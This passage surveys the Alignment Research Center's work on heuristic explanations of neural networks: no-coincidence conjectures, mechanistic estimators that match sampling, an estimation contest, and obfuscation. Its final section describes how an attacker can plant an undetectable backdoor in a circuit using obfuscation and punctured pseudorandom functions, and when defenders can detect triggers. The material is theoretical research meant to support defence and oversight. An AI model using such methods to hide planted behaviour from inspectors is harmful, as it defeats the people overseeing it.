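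Another reader argued that no one could ever prove a counterexample. Suppose someone described an infinite family of circuits and proved that they all have property P. The proof has a fixed length, so with small changes it could serve as advice for any circuit in the family. V can safely accept valid proofs, since only circuits with P have them. Neyman replied that this argument rules out only refutations that give specific circuits. Someone might instead show that every possible V misses some circuit with P, without being able to identify the circuit.

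The conjecture may be impossible to prove. ARC thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, meaning that they can neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to show that no circuit too large for V to test exhaustively has property P by luck. The estimated probability of e^(−2ⁿ) makes such a circuit extremely unlikely, but it doesn't prove that none exists. The claim that Conway's sequence never returns to 8 may be unprovable for the same reason.

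ARC nonetheless considers it realistic to find a specific V that probably works. This V would be a step towards a formal language for heuristic arguments, since it would check whether an argument makes P(C) plausible. The conjecture itself is weaker and would be true even if the advice V accepts had no natural interpretation as a description of the circuit's structure.

Theoretical computer scientists are divided. Neyman, who has discussed the conjecture with several of them, says that many think it is false.

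### Making the verifier more reliable

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary, and Neyman calls it a lazy way to avoid more detailed questions. De Bona showed that, under an extra assumption, a verifier that works for 99% of circuits can be turned into one that works for 99.99%, or for any share below 100%. He calculates these percentages over only the circuits without property P, which makes almost no difference because P is so rare.

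The argument starts with a verifier V₀ that satisfies the conjecture. Its *false accepts*, the circuits without P for which it accepts some advice, make up at most 1% of the circuits without P. Recognising false accepts is a problem in NP, because the accepted advice and an input that violates P together form a short certificate. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so there is an efficient translation f that turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false accept.

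The improved verifier V₁ takes two advice strings and accepts C only if V₀ accepts C with the first and f(C) with the second. If C has property P, it is not a false accept, so f(C) also has P and V₀ accepts both circuits with suitable advice. V₁ therefore still accepts every circuit with P. If C is a false accept, f(C) lacks P, and V₀ may accept no advice for f(C). In that case V₁ correctly rejects C.

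De Bona has to assume that this happens often enough. His assumption, *Reduction-Regularity*, is that for some fixed δ > 0, one can always choose the translation so that at least a fraction δ of the translated false accepts are not themselves false accepts. Each round then multiplies the share of false accepts by at most 1 − δ, so after m rounds the share is at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ. With δ = 0.1, 44 rounds are enough to reduce it from 1% to 0.01%.

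If a translation can square the size of a circuit, each round can double the exponent in the bound on V's running time, and 44 rounds can multiply that exponent by about 18 trillion. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed level of reliability, but De Bona's bound grows exponentially as the permitted share of mistakes shrinks.

De Bona considers the assumption reasonable but acknowledges that it could fail, because the translated circuits might keep whatever structure made V₀ fail. He suggests translating in several steps, which might remove that structure. But a translation follows a fixed procedure, so its outputs make up a tiny fraction of random circuits. The conjecture therefore allows V₀ to accept nearly all of them, just as it allows V₀ to accept every C′ in ARC's own translation.

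Hilton replied that he didn't see why Reduction-Regularity should be true. He found the amplified conjecture plausible anyway, as long as the required computation may grow exponentially, and said that an unconditional proof of the amplification would not make him much less confident in the principle. De Bona also mentioned a stronger assumption under which the computation might grow only in proportion to the logarithm of one over the share of mistakes. Neyman pointed out that this would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a polynomial amount of computation would be enough to bring the share of mistakes below one circuit, and V would never be wrong. Neyman thinks NP = coNP is unlikely to be both true and easy to prove. De Bona answered that such slow growth also requires every translation to take little computation however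 many rounds there are, which he called optimistic.

### Versions for neural networks

The conjecture is about reversible circuits with random gates. ARC says it may lose faith in the idea that neural networks can be explained if the conjecture is false, but neither a proof nor a refutation would directly establish anything about neural networks.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed a version of the conjecture for networks with random weights. They first determined when such networks behave like random functions, using the correlation between a network's outputs on two different inputs, which is 0 if the outputs are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Each layer changes this correlation in a way that depends on the function its units apply. In very wide networks whose units replace negative numbers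 with zero (ReLU), a correlation of 0 becomes about 0.32 after one more layer, then 0.49, and eventually approaches 1. Deep ReLU networks therefore give nearly the same output for every input, like ARC's first random circuits. If the function is not linear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs, as the S-shaped function tanh does, the correlation shrinks towards 0 instead. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU has the same effect.

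Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s produces an output whose n numbers are all negative. The two conditions on V are the same as in ARC's version. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

As stated, however, the property is not rare. Each output number is negative half the time, so a given input produces n negative numbers with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and on average one of the 2ⁿ inputs does so. If the outputs are nearly independent, the chance that no input does is about 1/e, or 37%. V would then have to accept some advice for 37% of random networks and reject all advice for 99% of them, which is impossible. Networks with 2n inputs and n outputs would avoid this problem, because the chance that no input produces n negative numbers would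 again be about e^(−2ⁿ).

The randomness result for the networks is also weaker than the one for reversible circuits. Gay and colleagues proved that the dependence between the circuits' outputs is exponentially small, while Dunbar and Aaronson's bound on the dependence between a network's outputs is only polynomially small in the network's width. Dunbar and Aaronson say that matching the circuits might take exponentially wide networks.

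A version for transformers exists only as a rough sketch by a reader in the comments on ARC's post. In this version, the coincidence is a low average loss when a transformer predicts text from some random process, and V should accept no advice for 99% of transformers. This is closer to what ARC wants to explain, but it may have the same weakness as ARC's first version for circuits. The advice could be a few texts that the transformer predicts well, which always exist if its average loss is low. A transformer with random weights spreads its predictions almost evenly over all possible words, so it would probably have no such texts. V could then tell the two transformers apart without learning anything about how the low-loss one works.

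## Can an estimate from the weights match running the network?

The conjecture about reversible circuits concerns whether an explanation exists and doesn't specify how accurate an estimate based on it should be. In 2025, ARC adopted the goal of matching sampling, which sets a numerical standard for accuracy.

The Alignment Research Center uses a toy case to show how understanding a network could help. Suppose a program flags a network's output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see this once. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results, for a total of about three million runs.

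The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always held together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. An explanation of the network therefore has to include any connection between the conditions.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that such estimates always exist. Let M be an *architecture*, the fixed plan of a network, and let θ be its weights. M_θ(x) is the network's output for a random input x. In its first form, the principle says that every architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For any weights θ there is an advice string π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

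- G(θ, π, ε) takes at most about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- The squared error of G(θ, π, ε) is at most ε² Var[M_θ(x)], where Var is the variance of the output over random inputs.
- G is mechanistic.

The estimate's squared error must be no larger than the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. For example, if ε = 0.01, the estimate can take as long as 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4, so the estimate must be within half a percentage point of the true average.

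This version fails because the advice can contain the answer. Someone could calculate the network's average output by any method, however slow, and write it into π for G to copy. The estimate would be perfect without explaining anything about the network.

ARC's repair uses the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to answer many questions about it. The network now reads two inputs, a *context* c and a random input x. For a chess-playing program, c could be a position and x the random choices in the rest of the game. The advice has to be fixed before c is chosen at random, and G then estimates the average output for that particular c. The time limit stays the same, and the bound on the error becomes

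E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

If c has 100 bits, a table of answers would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, far too many to fit in an advice string about as long as the weights. The bound applies to the average over contexts because no estimator could do well on all of them. A context might be an arbitrary program for the network to run, and π can't contain an explanation of a program chosen after π was written.

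Ordinary sampling meets the first two conditions without any advice, so the conjecture has content only because of the third.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In its main example, an estimator is given a simple argument suggesting that a network's average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would return 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20, because nothing in the argument connects those 100 outputs to the rest. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator should return 1 once it has that explanation.

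The same rule applies inside the network. If two units are correlated on 100 sample inputs, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume they are correlated in general. In its 2026 account, the Alignment Research Center extends this rule to samples from a calculated description of an earlier layer, and to any complicated object derived from the network and then tested on samples.

A mechanistic estimate may still use random choices, though. The account considers the Liouville function, which is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. Suppose we want to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰ from its values at 1,000 of them chosen at random. Sampling divides the sum of those values by 1,000. The mechanistic estimate treats the unseen values as unrelated to the seen ones and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it divides the same sum by 2³⁰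 and returns almost exactly 0. If the values behave like coin flips, the mechanistic estimate is typically off by about 0.00003 and sampling by about 0.03.

The mechanistic estimate would be very inaccurate if the function had a hidden bias. ARC holds that there would then be a heuristic argument for the bias, which someone could supply as advice. For this function, the Riemann hypothesis implies that the sum of the values grows about as slowly as a sum of coin flips.

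Real inputs complicate the definition further, because nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. An estimator has to learn this from data. ARC accepts sampling for the inputs but not for the analysis of the network. Training has optimised the weights to look good to people, possibly misleadingly, while nothing comparable has optimised the data.

### Why structure should be enough

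Suppose a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of its inputs, while an estimate that treats its gates as independent gives 50%. Running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs can detect the difference. If the outputs were unrelated, a gap this large across 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would be too unlikely to be chance, so some structure in the circuit must explain it.

Different gates may share inputs, which the advice can point out. Or only the first 10 bits may affect the output. Those bits have 1,024 settings, and a random function of them is typically 1.6 percentage points away from 50%, so 49% needs no further explanation. The advice then only has to say that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can run the circuit on the 1,024 settings. If it doesn't have time for all of them, it runs as many as it can and assumes 50% for the rest. We can calculate the typical error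 of both methods in percentage points.

| Runs | Sampling | Checking settings once each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

The advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where checking halves the typical error. ARC expects many problems to have a range of budgets where even the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle requires only a match. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling for all possible weights will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain so much structure.

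ARC also tried to prove something stronger. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite *cumulative squared error*, the sum of its squared errors as the budget grows. Sampling has an infinite total because its squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Checking each setting once gives a total of only about 1/8, however many settings there are.

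Hilton and colleagues found estimators with a finite total for several problems, including the fraction of variable settings that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model, used in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, disproved the general conjecture by finding a counterexample. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which doesn't require an estimator to beat sampling.

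### Advice that nobody can check

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called *train and explain*. A training algorithm T uses random bits s to set the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and outputs weights T(s). The principle is that some explaining algorithm E reads the same s, takes at most a constant factor longer than T, and produces advice E(s) that makes the estimator as accurate as sampling on average over s and c. E would follow the training and build up the explanation as T builds up structure in the weights. The original version is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can pick the worst weights and E the most helpful advice.

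The estimator does not have to verify the advice in either version, whereas the conjecture about reversible circuits requires a verifier that rejects all advice for 99% of random circuits. The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons why unverified advice is acceptable. The first is that a solution to the train-and-explain version is already guaranteed to be accurate on average over the randomness of training, whether or not G can check what E produced.

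The second is that some true advice has no short verification. Suppose T tries a huge number of random weights and keeps those whose average output is furthest from what their structure suggests. E follows the search, so it can correctly say that the chosen weights are unlucky, but it can't give a short proof.

The extreme case is an architecture in which each θ gives an independent random function with outputs 0 and 1. If θ has 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, and the most unusual one has an average output about 37 standard deviations from 50%. Someone who deliberately chose that θ could state this in the advice. An estimator that didn't accept the claim would need more time to match sampling, by a factor of about the length of θ. ARC thinks this would take too much compute for real networks.

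This changes the earlier view that advice describes only structure, not luck. ARC now says that advice should report luck that the training process selected, but not luck that arose by accident. The guarantee also covers only advice from E, so an estimator that accepts unverified claims has no protection against advice from anyone else.

### Compression as advice

ARC calls a program θ *efficiently compressible* if a much shorter program can rebuild θ in time proportional to θ's length and then run it. The shorter program is a form of advice that could be verified. If every program with structure is compressible in this way, then a program that can't be compressed has no structure for advice to point out, and a method that works for random programs might work for it too.

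The proposal is to first find an estimator that works for every incompressible program without advice. For any other program, the advice is its shortest efficient compression. The main estimator checks that this compression rebuilds the program, then applies the first estimator to the compressed version. This approach would cover every architecture, because a general-purpose computer program can simulate any network.

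Even the first step, applying the matching sampling principle to random programs without advice, would be a bold claim. A single estimator would have to get steadily more accurate as it gets more time. Every program has some chance of being drawn, so the estimator's error would have to shrink to zero for each one, including those with very intricate structure. ARC expects that such an estimator would have to search for structure systematically.

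By 2026 the Alignment Research Center no longer thought that the approach worked quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a *one-way function*, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to its weights. The output could have a simple pattern that affects everything the network does next, even though the weights look random. The advice should then compress the function's output rather than the weights. A related idea is for the advice to describe a structured probability distribution from which the weights look like a typical random draw. It is also unclear whether anyone could find the compression during training.

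### Half-spaces and other random products

ARC began with problems that have no trained weights and so need no advice. The first was to estimate what fraction of all directions lies in the intersection of k random half-spaces in n dimensions. Each half-space is defined by a random vector v and contains every point x whose dot product v·x is at least zero. The fraction is also the probability that all k units of a one-layer network with random weights are active for a random input direction.

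Each half-space contains half of all directions, so treating the k half-spaces as independent gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵏ for the fraction of directions in all of them. For two vectors 60 degrees apart, this estimate is 0.25, but the true fraction is 1/3. ARC's method approximates the yes-or-no function of the first half-space with a polynomial, multiplies that polynomial by the function of the next half-space, approximates the product with another polynomial, and repeats this until it has included every vector. The estimate is the average of the final polynomial. In many dimensions, a polynomial with only a constant and a linear term gives about 0.330 for the two vectors. With more computation, the method can use polynomials of higher degree.

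The direct way to find the best polynomial takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, while sampling takes time proportional to 1/ε². ARC reduced this to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, by writing the polynomials in a different form. ARC has not solved the problem for half-spaces whose vectors come from an arbitrary normal distribution or from a learning algorithm.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* generalises the method to any average of a product F(c₁, x) × … × F(c_k, x) with random c₁ to c_k. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the partial product after each one so that it doesn't grow too large. The remaining factors are random draws from a known distribution, so the estimator can keep the features of the partial product that typically affect the final average most and drop the rest.

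This roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for half-spaces and for counting the solutions of random logical formulas. It falls further behind sampling for permanents of random tables of 0s and 1s, where the permanent counts the ways to assign people to jobs. In 2025 ARC listed permanents among its successes, but those were for tables of +1s and −1s, a case ARC now calls trivial because the terms of the sum are uncorrelated.

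### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's clearest result concerns the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with n inputs, n outputs, and L hidden layers of n units each. The weights and inputs are independent normal random variables with mean 0. The weights have variance 2/n and the inputs have variance 1. The task is to estimate one network's average output over random inputs, given its weights. Much of the earlier theory instead fixes the input and averages over all possible weights.

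The method is cumulant propagation, the technique from 2022 that follows means, covariances and their higher-order counterparts through a circuit. It works layer by layer:

1. The cumulants of the inputs are known exactly. Each input has variance 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. Multiplying by a layer's weights produces weighted sums, and the cumulants of these sums follow exactly from the earlier ones.
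3. Each unit then applies its function, here ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm approximates this function by a polynomial, which makes it possible to calculate the new cumulants approximately.
4. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order K, drops most of the rest, and goes on to the next layer. The estimate is the mean at the output.

In the first layer, for example, each unit's input is normal with a variance of about 2, so its mean after ReLU is about 0.56. The second layer's inputs are no longer exactly normal, and their cumulants above order 2 measure how far they are from a normal distribution.

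A naive version of this method does worse than sampling. The covariance between two different units is only about 1/√n, so the higher powers of it that the algorithm ignores in step 3 are tiny when n is large. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, and neither the variance nor its powers shrink as n grows. Wu and colleagues therefore use a more exact calculation for cumulants that involve the same unit several times. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the next order. When they removed these two corrections, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

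With the corrections, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Following the cumulants of order K takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations per layer. Sampling needs about nᴷ runs for the same error, at about n² operations per layer each, for a total of about nᴷ⁺². The cumulant method therefore saves a factor of about n when the target error is 1/nᴷ. But K has to be a whole number, so if the error has to be slightly below 1/nᴷ, the algorithm must move up to order K + 1, and the advantage disappears. A *factorised* version stores the largest tables of cumulants in a compact form and saves another factor of about n when K is at least 3.

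Wu and colleagues proved two theorems from this. The basic algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², the same as sampling. The factorised version takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε² is at most of order 1/n². Both theorems hold on average over the random weights, for a fixed number of layers, as n grows without limit and ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. They also require polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover the networks in the experiments, although Wu and colleagues believe they can extend the theorems.

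The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. Wu and colleagues took each network's average over 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion, as the true average. The results below compare the factorised versions with sampling at width 256, using the same number of arithmetic operations for each.

| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
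| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher than sampling once K reaches 4 |

The error grows with depth because each layer adds to it. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a K-dependent constant times (L/n)ᴷ. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. The comparison with sampling counts operations rather than running time. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because operations that make up a small share of the total take most of the time. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this.

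The algorithm's advantage over sampling grows for rare outputs. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, it estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. They adjusted the weights of a network of width 8 to reduce its estimated difference from a random network of width 16. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

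### A contest against sampling

Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others in 2026 to improve on these results. Contestants write a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average output within a fixed number of operations. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. According to AIcrowd, which runs the contest, a program's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the allowed operations it uses, and any share below one half counts as one half.

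The organisers changed the networks in each round, and in Phase 1 made them four times deeper than in the warm-up, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | Operations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

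If we count each multiplication and each addition as one operation, all three budgets pay for about 65,000 runs of the network.

Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Phase 1 had tested networks with a layer-to-width ratio of 1/8, where ARC's analysis predicts large errors. The result doesn't rule out a mechanistic method winning on those networks, but nobody seems to have found one that does.

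*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), a Phase 1 entry, runs every network on the same fixed set of points. The points are chosen so that any polynomial of degree up to five has the same average over them as over the whole sphere. On the public test networks, the squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, against 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the Monte Carlo reference. ARC's quick test for a mechanistic method is whether it avoids random sampling. This method uses no randomness, but it still seems to rely on untried inputs resembling the ones it has tried.

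Other contestants mixed the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a write-up of a Phase 2 entry, describes an estimate that gives three quarters of the weight to a form of covariance propagation and one quarter to sampling. It reports an error about 25% below its baseline, using 9% of the allowed computation.

Phase 2 closed on October 17, 2026, and a contestant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on November 15. No final ranking appears to be public as of early December. A separate prize for the best algorithmic idea doesn't depend on the score alone. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

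### Networks with trained weights

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice after each small change that training makes to the weights.

Random weights make estimation easier because no combination of units matters much more than the others. In a wide random network, the units' activations are nearly normally distributed, and the low-order cumulants capture most of the deviation from normality. Training can make a few high-order cumulants large, because it selects weights for the units' joint behavior. An algorithm that drops all high-order cumulants would then miss what the network has learned, so the advice would have to specify which ones to track.

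ARC first seriously attempted this on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights is random and training changes only the second. Cumulant propagation doesn't work here, since the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC instead uses a polynomial in the inputs to approximate what the network computes before its final activation function. It stores the coefficients of the degree-d terms in a d-dimensional table. From these tables it can calculate all the cumulants of the polynomial's value, and from those the average after the activation function.

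For example, if the polynomial has only degree-2 terms, with coefficients in a square table A, its variance is twice the sum of the diagonal entries of A², and its third cumulant is eight times the same sum for A³. With terms of several degrees, each cumulant is an infinite sum over ways of combining the tables.

The tables can be the advice. ARC found that they fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer has more units than the number of times sampling could run the network, and believes an explaining algorithm could learn them during training. The difficulty is computing the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to add up enough terms directly. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress in November 2025. Even a full solution would cover only the narrow case of one trained layer and normally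 distributed inputs.

ARC has also studied networks that are fully trained but tiny. Its AlgZoo collection, published in January 2026, contains models with 8 to 1,408 weights. Some are transformers, and others are *recurrent* networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. ARC spent the most time on recurrent networks trained to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

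| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | How far ARC got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Explained, and far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less explained, and roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood, with no competitive estimate |

ARC counted 40 bits of surprise for the ten-weight network. It estimated the same network's accuracy to within one part in 13,000 with a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

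In the network with 432 weights, ARC identified what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. One holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one. Another holds the amount by which the most recent number exceeds that maximum, if it does. Others compute the maximum with a different number left out, which is useful because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that has 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time.

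But this doesn't explain the trained network. Most of the other 11 hidden units have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to those in its own network. It also hadn't accounted for its approximation errors, which matter more for the more complicated units. ARC knew roughly what some units do, but this didn't give it an estimate of how often the whole network is right.

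ARC has challenged others to produce an estimate that matches sampling for this network. Because a single estimate could be accurate by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the noisy copies. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough for a mechanistic estimate just to match sampling on most of the larger models in the collection, including this one.

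## If an explanation exists, can it be found?

ARC believes that the 432-weight network in AlgZoo has an explanation, but has not found one. *Returning to ARC* treats existence and discovery as separate bets. Christiano thinks it very likely that a good explanation always exists, but he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

For a neural network, finding the phenomenon means training the network. If a company uses a certain amount of computation to train a network that solves mathematics problems, then under the second bet a similar amount would be enough to explain why it can solve them. The no-coincidence principle doesn't imply this, because a short explanation could still take too long to find in practice, just as a 20-character password is nearly impossible to guess.

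### What the history of mathematics supports

Christiano supports the second bet by arguing that mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena during training, and he hopes it could also find the explanations if someone knew how to set up the search.

The historical record shows that people usually find an explanation eventually, but it is less informative about how much work that takes. Chebyshev noticed the bias in the primes by counting them, but explaining it required a method that Riemann published six years later. Mathematicians also tend to notice phenomena that are simple enough to describe, and these may be easier to explain than what a network learns during training, which nobody has to notice or describe first.

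Hadamard matrices are an awkward case for both bets. A *Hadamard matrix* is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The Hadamard conjecture states that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Suppose we fill a 20-by-20 table with +1s and −1s at random. Two rows agree in exactly 10 positions with probability 17.6%, and there are 190 pairs of rows. If we treat the pairs as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices among all 2⁴⁰⁰ tables is about 10⁻²³, but Hadamard matrices of this size do exist.

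Known constructions explain why Hadamard matrices of some sizes exist, but they don't cover every size in the conjecture. For example, writing each row of a Hadamard matrix twice, once followed by itself and once by its negative, gives a Hadamard matrix of double the size. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote in 2025 that ARC's team had looked for a simple argument for the whole conjecture and found none, although mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true. ARC is committed to saying that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. The second possibility would count against the idea that explanations are about as easy to find as phenomena.

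ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (Christiano, 2022) gives a different argument. Given a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks explanations, finding one becomes a search problem with a clear objective. If the explanation has no more parameters than the network, an exhaustive search for it should take no longer than an exhaustive search for the network. Finding the explanation through small training steps could likewise take no longer than training the network, as long as each small change to the network requires only an equally small change to the explanation.

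Christiano gave a counterexample to the assumption about size. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for a correlation between cells might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. He suggested that such an explanation could still be found by simulating random cells. A pattern like the *glider*, a small shape that travels across the grid, can cause a strong correlation only if it often arises from random cells, so a simulation about as long as the original computation should produce it too. He concluded that the bet was plausible, though he had neither a strong argument for it nor a clear counterexample.

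### How a program can hide its structure

Cryptography gives a reason to expect that some explanations can't be found. An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it still does the same thing but is hard to understand. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* makes random choices as it rewrites a circuit. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient program can determine from the rewritten version which of the two it came from.

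Suppose two circuits of the same size always output TRUE. The first is a scaled-up version of Hilton's example from surprise accounting, in which one half negates the other. The second outputs TRUE for a trivial reason and is padded with useless gates. If an efficient program could find the two opposite halves after obfuscation, it could tell the obfuscated circuits apart, which the definition rules out.

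An explanation still exists. Whoever ran the obfuscator can write down the original circuit, the reason it always outputs TRUE, and the random choices the obfuscator made. A verifier can then rerun the obfuscator with those choices and check that it produces the obfuscated circuit. This explanation is fairly short and quick to check, but someone who has only the obfuscated circuit can't find it. Obfuscation therefore threatens the second bet but not the first.

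According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed a version in 2021 that is secure if some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. ARC's 2026 account describes obfuscation as hiding everything about an algorithm except its inputs and outputs. That is stronger than the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation, and Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that some programs can't be hidden so completely. But the weaker property in the definition is enough to defeat any method claimed to find the structure in every finished network.

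### When can someone detect planted behaviour?

An attacker who plants a *backdoor* in a function has a reason to hide the structure behind it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function that answers yes or no. One input, the *trigger*, is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker must alter the function so that it gives the opposite answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. Random guessing succeeds half the time.

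Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers could pick the trigger, they could take any two similar functions and an input on which the two functions give different outputs, and a defender could not tell which function had been altered.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions the attacker can use, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights. The defender almost certainly wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

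The defender can win by predicting what the original function would have answered. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender trains a new model on the given function's answers to about 200,000 random inputs. There is at most a one in five chance that the original and given functions disagree on any of these inputs, so the new model usually learns the original behaviour. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the given function. The proof guarantees a win about 98.5% of the time.

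The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. If an efficient method can learn the class of functions, the same strategy works efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can protect the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist.

Their attacker starts with a *pseudorandom function*, whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates a circuit that computes it. To make the altered circuit, the attacker uses a *punctured* key, which works for every input except the trigger and doesn't reveal the answer for it. The attacker writes the opposite answer for the trigger into the circuit and obfuscates the result. The two circuits disagree on a single input out of 2ⁿ, and no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with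 unlimited time would almost always win, because a single input is far below the threshold.

For simpler functions, examining the mechanism can be faster than learning. A *decision tree* checks one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches an answer. If a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, at most about one in 1,000 random inputs needs 20 or more checks. Suppose the altered tree may disagree with the original on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. If both trees used fewer than 20 checks on the trigger, they would also disagree on every input with the same results on those checks, which is more than one input in 2⁴⁰. So at least one tree needs 20 or more checks for the trigger, and because the original rarely does, the altered tree almost always does. The defender can detect the trigger by running the altered tree once and counting the checks.

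The obvious extension of this idea, looking for gates that receive very unusual combinations of inputs, fails for Boolean formulas even without cryptography. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, although each of its gates receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active, but a defender would have to know how to rewrite it.

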